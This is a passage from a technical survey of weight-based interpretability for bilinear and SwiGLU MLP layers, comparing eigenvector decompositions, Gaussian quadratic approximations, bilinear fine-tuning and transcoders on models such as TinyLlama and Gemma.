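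Viewing the eigenvectors can also expose overfitting. In models trained without added noise, some eigenvectors put large weights on pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely appear. Pearce and colleagues used these eigenvectors to build adversarial masks, patterns that make the model misclassify an image when added to it. They built the masks from the weights alone. The masks reduced accuracy much more than random rearrangements of the same pixels did, which shows that the model uses these directions.

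In a harder test, Pearce and colleagues checked whether the method could recover a rule known in advance. They took the task from a public interpretability challenge. A classifier has to answer "true" if an image resembles either one particular picture of a 1 or the same picture with light and dark reversed. Earlier researchers worked out the rule from the challenge's original network, but they needed several methods, the training data and a hint.

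Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the same task and decomposed the difference between its "true" and "false" outputs. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and its eigenvector looked like the target picture. The model squares the image's dot product with this eigenvector, so an image that matches the eigenvector's positive regions and one that matches its negative regions both give a large value, which explains both halves of the rule.

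This task suits the method unusually well because the rule is close to the square of a single weighted sum. Pearce and colleagues had to train a new model, since the method does not apply to the challenge's original network. The new model needed biases to learn a threshold, and without them it learned quadratic patterns that did not generalise.

Individual eigenvectors can still be misleading. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, the three images that most activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. A negative eigenvector that detects a horizontal line in the middle probably cancels this response, so a researcher who looked only at the top one would misunderstand the model. Another eigenvector for the digit 1 has positive and negative regions that represent strokes with different slants. Its squared activation is large for either slant, so it too has more than one meaning.

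### A circuit for "not"

For the main language-model experiment, Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with bilinear MLPs and about 33 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They then trained TopK sparse autoencoders with K = 30 on the MLPs' inputs and outputs.

In layer 4, they found two output latents whose decoders are nearly opposite (cosine −0.975). Both are active on words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One makes words such as "good", "safe" and "nice" more likely to come next, and the other does the same for words such as "bad", "hurt" and "sad".

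The output latent that promotes positive words works like an AND of two groups of input latents. One group responds to negation, and the other promotes negative words. Interactions are weak within each group but strong between them, so the output latent activates only when there is a negation and a negative word is expected. An input latent that promotes positive words interacts with negation in the opposite direction.

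The eigenvalues have the same pattern as the two-dimensional example. Two stand out from the rest, at 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment latent on its own activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions nearly cancel. When a negation is also present, the positive eigenvector responds much more strongly. If s measures how strongly the model expects a negative word and n measures negation, the circuit roughly computes

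sn = ¼(s + n)² − ¼(s − n)².

The two squares cancel when s = 2 and n = 0. The result is 4 when s = 2 and n = 2, and −4 when s = −2 and n = 2.

The activation predicted from only these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the latent's real activation on tokens where the latent was active, and 0.76 when the activation was large. A correlation of 0.66 explains about 44 per cent of the variance, so other interactions also matter. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, so it shows that the method can find such circuits but not how often it does.

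### How much a few eigenvectors explain

To see whether other latents are as simple, Pearce and colleagues ran the same test on many output latents in the TinyStories model and two models they had trained on about 32 billion tokens of web text, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. In each model, they examined a layer about two thirds of the way up.

A single eigenvector predicted a latent's activation with an average correlation of about 0.65. With two eigenvectors, most latents had a correlation above 0.75. A latent's strong activations therefore often depend on very few directions, even though its interaction matrix could have hundreds of important ones.

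The test includes only tokens on which the latent is active, so it doesn't show how often a two-eigenvector approximation would be active when the latent is not. Pearce and colleagues report that correlations are generally lower on those other tokens, where small contributions dominate. Correlation is also unaffected by overall scale, so a prediction that is always half the correct size can still have a correlation of 1.

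These language-model results depend on the sparse autoencoders as well as the MLP's weights. Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders on one layer of the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before, and approximated their latents with two eigenvectors.

| Relative training time | Normalised reconstruction error | Mean correlation with two eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
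| 2 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.59 |

The correlation more than tripled while the reconstruction error barely changed, so autoencoders with nearly the same error can have latents that give very different impressions of how simple the layer is. Better-trained latents fit the layer's structure more closely, but the same weights can look simple or complicated depending on the output directions.

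The need for autoencoders also weakens the main advantage of working from weights, which is that once researchers have chosen an output direction, its eigenvectors hold for every possible input. In a deep language model, the useful output directions come from an autoencoder trained on a sample of text. If the sample lacks some behaviour, the autoencoder may have no latent for it, and researchers might never examine the right direction. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and suggest learning a sparse dictionary from the tensor itself.

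### The cost of training without the activation function

A bilinear model is useful only if it performs about as well as a gated one. In Shazeer's early comparison, the bilinear layer performed close to SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues repeated the comparison with six-layer TinyStories models of about 30 million parameters.

| Comparison | Bilinear loss | ReGLU loss | SwiGLU loss |
|---|---|---|---|
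| Same amount of training data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

With the same data, the bilinear model's loss was 0.016 higher than SwiGLU's. SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6 per cent fewer passes through the data. With the same training time, the difference almost disappeared because the bilinear layer runs slightly faster. Pearce and colleagues note that a more efficient implementation could change the timing result.

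*Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (Riggs, 2026) makes a similar comparison at about 500 million parameters. Riggs trained four models on web text until they reached a loss of 3.0, and found that bilinear and SwiGLU layers performed almost the same. He also replaced the softmax in attention with a product of two attention patterns, so that attention, like a bilinear layer, uses only multiplication and addition. That version needed about 4 per cent more data to reach that loss. In smaller models, about the size of GPT-2 small, the fully multiplicative versions did much worse. Riggs suspects this is because he started from code that others had carefully tuned for standard attention at that size.

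An existing gated model can also become bilinear through further training. SwiGLU's activation is a special case of

Swish_β(z) = z · sigmoid(βz),

with β = 1. At β = 0, the sigmoid is always ½ and the function is just z/2, so the layer is bilinear. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered β from 1 to 0 in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, over 120 million tokens and then trained it on 280 million more. Its loss ended about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that received the same extra training but kept its activation function. This corresponds to about 5 per cent higher perplexity. The gap was still narrowing, and they had tried only one schedule.

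These results suggest that removing the activation function reduces performance only slightly in models of up to about a billion parameters. They don't show whether this holds for models hundreds of times larger, or after the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Gemma, Llama and Qwen all keep the activation function. Someone who wants to explain one of these models as it is cannot first replace its layers with bilinear ones, because the fine-tuning this requires produces a different model, whose circuits may differ.

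### Several layers at once

The method so far explains one layer. *Weight-based Decomposition* extends it to a stack of bilinear layers by working backwards. Each eigenvector of the last layer becomes an output direction for the layer before, which gives a new set of eigenvectors, and so on to the input. With 300 eigenvectors per output direction, the number for each digit grows to 90,000 with two layers and 27 million with three. The paper therefore describes this approach as impractical for very large models. The approach also does not handle attention.

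*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) avoids this growth by simplifying all the layers together. Its algorithm rewrites each layer's activations in new coordinates without changing the network's output, then removes the coordinates that contribute least to the whole network. In a three-layer classifier for photographs of house numbers, it removed about 70 per cent of the coordinates without losing accuracy. Examining each layer separately had not shown that so many could be removed.

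They also found that the first two layers were almost linear. About 90 per cent of the size of those layers' interaction tensors came from products with the constant entry, and multiplying by a constant is linear. Most of the true multiplication happened in the last layer.

Their networks were slightly less accurate than ReLU ones, scoring from 83.8 per cent with one layer to 86.5 per cent with four, compared with 85.7 to 88.0 per cent for ReLU. The algorithm also scales poorly to wide models, because its memory use grows with the cube of the width and its running time with the fourth power. Their classifier had a width of 256, so at Gemma 3 4B's width of 2,560, each layer would need about 1,000 times as much memory and 10,000 times as much computation.

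Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use the same kind of structure to compare whole networks. They calculate a cosine similarity between the tensors of two bilinear networks, which equals 1 only if the networks compute the same function up to a positive scale factor. They tested this measure by training an image classifier to label any picture with a small black diamond as a 9. They could not detect this rule by comparing outputs on ordinary images, but they could detect it with the tensor similarity and trace it to the output for 9.

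Such a test could detect when a transcoder matches an MLP's outputs on ordinary text but computes them differently. But it only works on networks built from multiplication and addition, so it cannot compare a ReLU transcoder with a SwiGLU layer. It also averages over random Gaussian inputs instead of real ones, so differences that never matter in practice can lower the score. The largest test so far used a two-layer language model.

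### Quadratic latents for ordinary models

*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) applies bilinear layers to models that are not bilinear. It describes an autoencoder whose latents are each the product of two linear functions of an activation vector x. The autoencoder reconstructs every product x_j x_k rather than x itself. Unlike a ReLU latent, each of these latents can be negative, has no threshold and has the same value for x and −x.

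Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues trained such autoencoders on the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, which uses SwiGLU. In every layer tested, latents that combine several squares reconstructed the products better than latents that square a single direction. Many of the combined latents respond to groups of related tokens that a single direction would not capture. One is positive on the word "for" in phrases such as "for example" and negative on other uses of the word.

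These latents are less stable than the eigenvectors of a bilinear layer because the autoencoder has to learn them. Individual latents agreed by 15 to 50 per cent between autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training encouraged sparsity. The overall subspaces agreed by more than 90 per cent when sparsity levels were similar.

A bilinear autoencoder can therefore reveal quadratic structure in a gated model's activations, but like other autoencoders, it cannot show how the SwiGLU layer computed them.

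## Applying weight-based analysis to SwiGLU and comparing it with transcoders

A SwiGLU layer has no interaction matrices, because σ makes its output more complicated than a sum of products. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers can stack the layer's three weight matrices into one table with three indices, but this table doesn't describe what the layer computes. Researchers have to approximate a Gemma, Llama or Qwen layer with a bilinear layer, or convert it into one, before they can analyze it from its weights. How well this works depends on how far SwiGLU is from bilinear.

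### The bilinear half of SwiGLU

SiLU is the sum of a straight line and a symmetric curve:

SiLU(g) = ½g + ½g·tanh(g/2).

Multiplying by u gives the neuron's activation:

SiLU(g)u = ½gu + ½g·tanh(g/2)·u.

The bilinear term, ½gu, is half of what a bilinear neuron computes. The tanh term is small when g is close to zero. When g is far from zero, it is almost as large as the bilinear term. It adds to the bilinear term if g is positive and cancels it if g is negative.

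| g | u | Bilinear term | Tanh term | SwiGLU activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.07 | 8.57 |
| −3 | 3 | −4.5 | 4.07 | −0.43 |
| −3 | −3 | 4.5 | −4.07 | 0.43 |

A SwiGLU neuron therefore computes about ½gu when g is near zero, about gu when g is large and positive, and almost nothing when g is large and negative, so no single multiple of gu fits all three cases.

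Replacing the input x with −x reverses the signs of both g and u. The bilinear term stays the same and the tanh term changes sign, so adding the layer's outputs at x and −x gives exactly the output of the bilinear layer with the same weights. GELU-gated layers have the same property. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) uses it to recover a gated layer's weights from its inputs and outputs.

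Two SwiGLU neurons can produce the same cancellation within one layer. If the second neuron has the first one's output direction but the opposite gate and up weights, their activations add up to

SiLU(g)u + SiLU(−g)(−u) = gu.

At g = u = 3, for example, the activations are 8.57 and 0.43, which sum to 9. A SwiGLU layer with twice as many neurons can therefore copy any bilinear layer exactly, which no finite number of ReLU latents can do. Researchers could search trained models for such pairs, which have opposite input weights and matching output directions.

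A blog post, *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc.*, writes the SwiGLU activation as sigmoid(g)·gu, which is a bilinear neuron multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. It suggests that the eigenvector analysis of bilinear layers might therefore work on SwiGLU unchanged. *Appendix to "Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc."* proves that if an input direction x has a strong effect in the bilinear layer, then either x or −x has at least half that effect in the SwiGLU layer, in the limit of very large inputs.

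The limit is unnecessary because the SwiGLU outputs at x and −x always add up to the bilinear output, so at least one of them must be at least half as large as the bilinear output. If the bilinear output is 10, the two SwiGLU outputs could be 5 and 5, or 10 and 0. But a real token gives only the output at x, and the larger output might be at −x. According to the appendix, other directions that the bilinear analysis misses could also have even stronger effects in SwiGLU. Neither post reports any experiments.

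### A quadratic approximation in closed form

Researchers can also approximate the layer with the closest quadratic function instead of ignoring σ. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for the linear and quadratic functions that approximate a layer with the smallest mean squared error, for both plain MLPs and gated layers. The formulas require the layer's weights and the mean and covariance of its inputs.

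They also need an assumption about the inputs, which is that they follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution or a mixture of several. Belrose and Rigg choose the Gaussian because it assumes the least about the inputs beyond their mean and covariance. It also makes the mathematics tractable. The gate and up values are weighted sums of the inputs, so they are jointly Gaussian too, and the average activation is

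E[σ(g)u] = E[σ(g)]E[u] + Cov(g, u)E[σ′(g)].

The fit also depends on how the activation varies with each input entry x_j. To calculate this, Belrose and Rigg split u and x_j into a part that is linear in g and a remainder that is independent of g:

u = α₁ + β₁g + ε₁ and x_j = α₂ + β₂g + ε₂.

Multiplying these out gives

E[σ(g)u x_j] = β₁β₂E[σ(g)g²] + (α₁β₂ + α₂β₁)E[σ(g)g] + (α₁α₂ + Cov(ε₁, ε₂))E[σ(g)].

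Every average on the right that contains σ depends only on g, so a problem with thousands of input dimensions reduces to integrals over one variable. These integrals have exact formulas for GELU, and numerical integration gives precise values for SiLU. The quadratic fit also needs averages involving pairs of input entries, which reduce in the same way.

For a single neuron with Gaussian inputs, the best quadratic can also be written as

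σ(g)u ≈ k + E[σ′(g)u]δg + E[σ(g)]δu + E[σ′(g)]δg δu + ½E[σ″(g)u]δg²,

where δg and δu are deviations from the mean and k is a constant. This resembles a Taylor expansion, but it averages the derivatives over all inputs, whereas the tangent plane that a single latent computes uses the derivatives at one point.

The coefficient of the product, E[σ′(g)], depends on how open the gate usually is. For SiLU and a gate with standard deviation 1, it is about 1 if the mean gate value is 2, exactly ½ if the mean is 0, and about 0 if the mean is −2. An analysis that ignores σ gives the product the same weight in all three cases. The quadratic approximation largely leaves out neurons whose gates are usually closed. Summing the quadratic terms over all neurons gives an interaction matrix for each output direction, which researchers can decompose into eigenvectors as they would for a bilinear layer.

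Belrose and Rigg tested the method on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST, and not on a gated layer. At the end of training, the quadratic approximation explained more than 95 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs on artificial samples from a Gaussian mixture that imitates the digit images. MNIST suits the method unusually well, because people find it hard to tell such samples from real digits.

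They also checked whether the approximation finds directions that the network uses. From the linear version, they calculated the ten most important directions in the 784-dimensional input space and removed them from the test images. Removing four lowered the network's accuracy below 50 per cent, and removing all ten lowered it almost to chance, although people could still read the digits.

The quadratic version requires a lot of computation because an MNIST image has 307,720 pairwise products of pixels, and the covariance matrix of those products has about 95 billion entries. Belrose and Rigg therefore calculated the coefficients for inputs with independent, standard Gaussian entries, which makes this matrix diagonal. They then adjusted the coefficients by training on samples from the mixture.

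A single Gaussian with any covariance avoids the problem, because a change of coordinates makes its entries independent. The result is still large for a language model. Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 input dimensions, which give about 3.3 million pairwise products for each output direction.

### One neuron worked through

Suppose g and u are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. Then E[σ′(g)] is ½, E[SiLU(g)] is about 0.207 and the other coefficients are zero, so the best quadratic approximation is

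SiLU(g)u ≈ ½gu + 0.207u.

The activation has a variance of 0.356. The product ½gu contributes 0.250 and the linear term contributes 0.043. The two are uncorrelated, so together they explain 82 per cent of the variance (0.293 / 0.356). The product alone explains 70 per cent. For a GeGLU neuron, the best quadratic is ½gu + 0.28u, which explains 78 per cent.

These figures don't change much with the spread of the gate. If g has a standard deviation of 2 or 3, the best quadratic explains about 78 per cent for SwiGLU. Correlation between g and u doesn't necessarily make the fit worse either. If u always equals g, the best quadratic explains 86 per cent.

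The remaining error comes mostly from strong activations. At g = u = 1, the approximation gives 0.71 and the neuron gives 0.73. At g = u = 3, the approximation gives 5.1 and the neuron gives 8.6. At g = −3 and u = 3, the gate is nearly closed and the neuron gives −0.43, but the approximation gives −3.9.

### Why real activations may fit worse

The quadratic approximation fits large gate values badly, so its accuracy depends on how often they occur. If the gate follows a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, with the same variance, the share explained in the example above falls from 82 to 74 per cent. When gate values are large and symmetric around zero, the share is approximately

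½ + ½(E|g|)² / E[g²].

The heavier the tails, the smaller the fraction on the right, and in the worst case only half the variance is explained.

Shabalin and Piotrowski show one neuron in Gemma 3 4B whose activations fit a mixture of Laplace distributions better than a Gaussian. This doesn't prove that its gate values have heavy tails, because the product of two independent Gaussian values is also sharply peaked with heavy tails. However, *PowLU* (2026) and *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* give a reason to expect extreme values in SwiGLU models. Both attribute outliers during training to SwiGLU's quadratic growth, which amplifies large inputs. A few such outliers could dominate the squared error.

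Large gate values are hard to fit with a quadratic mainly when they have both signs. In Gemma 3 4B, strong activations mostly have positive gates, which a quadratic can fit well with a coefficient near 1 for the product. However, the Gaussian formula can't account for this because it uses only the mean and covariance.

For example, suppose g is 0 on 98 per cent of tokens and 5 on the rest, while u is independent of g and has mean zero. The neuron's activation is then either 0 or 4.97u, and the quadratic 0.993gu matches it exactly. Given the same mean and covariance, the Gaussian formula sets the coefficient of gu to about 0.54 and predicts only 2.8u when g is 5. The error comes from the Gaussian assumption, not the quadratic form. Belrose and Rigg recommend starting from their formula in such cases and then training the coefficients on real inputs.

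A simpler test would be to record the gate and up values on ordinary text and replace σ(g) in each neuron with the straight line a + bg that minimises the average of

u²(σ(g) − a − bg)².

Each activation would then be au + bgu, so the layer would become quadratic without gradient training. Measuring FVU and KL after this replacement in Gemma or Llama would show how much of the model's computation a quadratic can represent. The measured FVU would be an upper bound on the FVU of the best quadratic, since fitting all the neurons jointly could only reduce it.

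### Turning a SwiGLU model into a bilinear one

Fine-tuning can remove the tanh term instead of approximating it. With the Swish function that Pearce and colleagues used on TinyLlama, a neuron computes

Swish_β(g)u = ½gu + ½g·tanh(βg/2)·u.

Lowering β from 1 to 0 gradually shrinks the tanh term to zero while the rest of the model adapts. This raised TinyLlama's loss by about 0.05 and needed only one GPU. Pearce and colleagues note that β = 1.7 approximates GELU, so a GeGLU model such as Gemma could in principle start from that value. The TinyLlama result shows that fine-tuning can produce a bilinear layer with a modest increase in loss, although *Tensor Methods for Language Models* states that such a layer has to be trained from scratch.

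Keeping the original weights may be important. *Taming Llama* (2026), a blog post about running language models on private data, describes replacing some SwiGLU layers in a compressed Llama 2 with randomly initialised quadratic polynomials. After fine-tuning, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, had fallen from 75.0 to 24.6 per cent, about the level of guessing. This was one informal experiment, and it differed from the TinyLlama one in several ways besides the starting weights.

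Another approach is to train new models with a nonlinearity that disturbs the bilinear structure less. Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, propose a gate function that, with their settings, is

σ(g) = sign(g)(|g| − 0.01) / (1 + 0.5|g|).

The gate stays close to g for moderately small values and levels off towards 2 or −2 for large ones. Abohwo and Mosen trained image classifiers with this gate and calculated eigenvectors from the weights as if the layer were bilinear. The most important eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a truly bilinear classifier, and none fell below 0.5.

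Small language models trained on TinyStories reached a loss of 1.902 with the new gate, 1.904 with SwiGLU and 1.907 with a bilinear layer. These differences are very small, and Abohwo and Mosen did not analyse the language models' eigenvectors. As with the MemGLU gate described earlier, a negative value of the new gate reverses the activation instead of suppressing it. The similarity of the eigenvectors therefore doesn't show that ignoring σ would work equally well for SwiGLU.

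### Squares and thresholds on the same neuron

For a single neuron, the eigenvectors and the neuron-aligned latents of a transcoder point in nearly the same directions, gate plus up and gate minus up. The bilinear analysis squares the input's component along each direction, while a latent applies a threshold to it:

- Squares: ¼(g + u)² − ¼(g − u)²
- Thresholds: ReLU(2(g + u) − 4) − ReLU(2(g − u) − 4)

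The eigenvectors and effective encoders point in the same directions if the gate and up weight vectors have equal length. Otherwise, the directions differ because the eigenvectors come from adding and subtracting the two weight vectors after scaling them to equal length, while the effective encoders use the original lengths. If the weight vectors are perpendicular and one is twice as long as the other, the eigenvector for gate plus up still has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the corresponding effective encoder.

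The table compares the two methods with the SwiGLU neuron and adds the Gaussian approximation, ½gu + 0.207u.

| g | u | SwiGLU | Squares (gu) | Gaussian approximation | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 35.9 | 36 | 19.2 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.57 | 9 | 5.12 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.92 | 4 | 2.83 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0 |
| −1 | 4 | −1.08 | −4 | −1.17 | 2 |
| −3 | −3 | 0.43 | 9 | 3.88 | 0 |

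The squares are most accurate when both values are large and positive, because they follow the curve of the product while the thresholded copy continues in a straight line. At g = u = −3, the thresholded copy does much better, because both latents are off when the gate is nearly closed. The Gaussian approximation is most accurate when g is 1 or −1 and u is 4. It compromises between an open and a closed gate, which makes it poor at both extremes.

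The derivatives follow a similar pattern. At g = 4 and u = 1, the product has slopes of 1 in g and 4 in u, close to the SwiGLU neuron's 1.05 and 3.93. At g = u = −3, the product's slopes are both −3, while the neuron's are only 0.26 and −0.14. The latents are off there, so their slopes are zero, which is closer to the neuron's.

Which error matters more depends on the values that occur in real text. Negative gate values are rare in Gemma 3 4B, which favours the squares. But the small outputs that leak through closed gates can matter for grammar, as described earlier. The pure product greatly exaggerates these outputs, and the thresholded copy omits them.

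For a whole layer, the two methods no longer give similar directions. Each eigenvector is computed for one output direction and combines the weights of every neuron that contributes to that direction. The eigenvectors for one output direction must be perpendicular, and there are fewer of them than neurons, so they can't match every neuron. A transcoder's latents don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than neurons.

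An eigenvector can also show that several neurons together compute something simple. For a SwiGLU layer, however, this description covers only the bilinear part. The tanh terms still depend on each neuron's own gate, and squares of a few shared directions can't represent them exactly.

The methods also differ in what they need and how far researchers have tested them. The table summarises them for SwiGLU and GeGLU layers.

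| Method | What it needs | What is exact | What is approximate | How it scales | Shown on Gemma or Llama? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvectors with σ ignored | Weights and a chosen output direction | The sum of the layer's outputs at x and −x | The output at x alone | One matrix per output direction, with 2,560 rows and columns for Gemma 3 4B | No |
| Gaussian quadratic | Weights and the inputs' mean and covariance | The best quadratic, if inputs are Gaussian | The output on real inputs | Coefficients grow with the square of the input dimension | No, only on ReLU image classifiers |
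| Fine-tuning to a bilinear model | Weights and further training, 400 million tokens for TinyLlama | Every product in the new model | The original model | Requires training the whole model | Only on TinyLlama, a small model with Llama's design |
| Transcoder | Many recorded inputs and outputs of the layer | Direct connections between latents, with attention and normalisation fixed | The layer's output and derivatives | Requires training up to hundreds of thousands of latents per layer | Yes, on Gemma models up to 27B and Llama models up to 8B |
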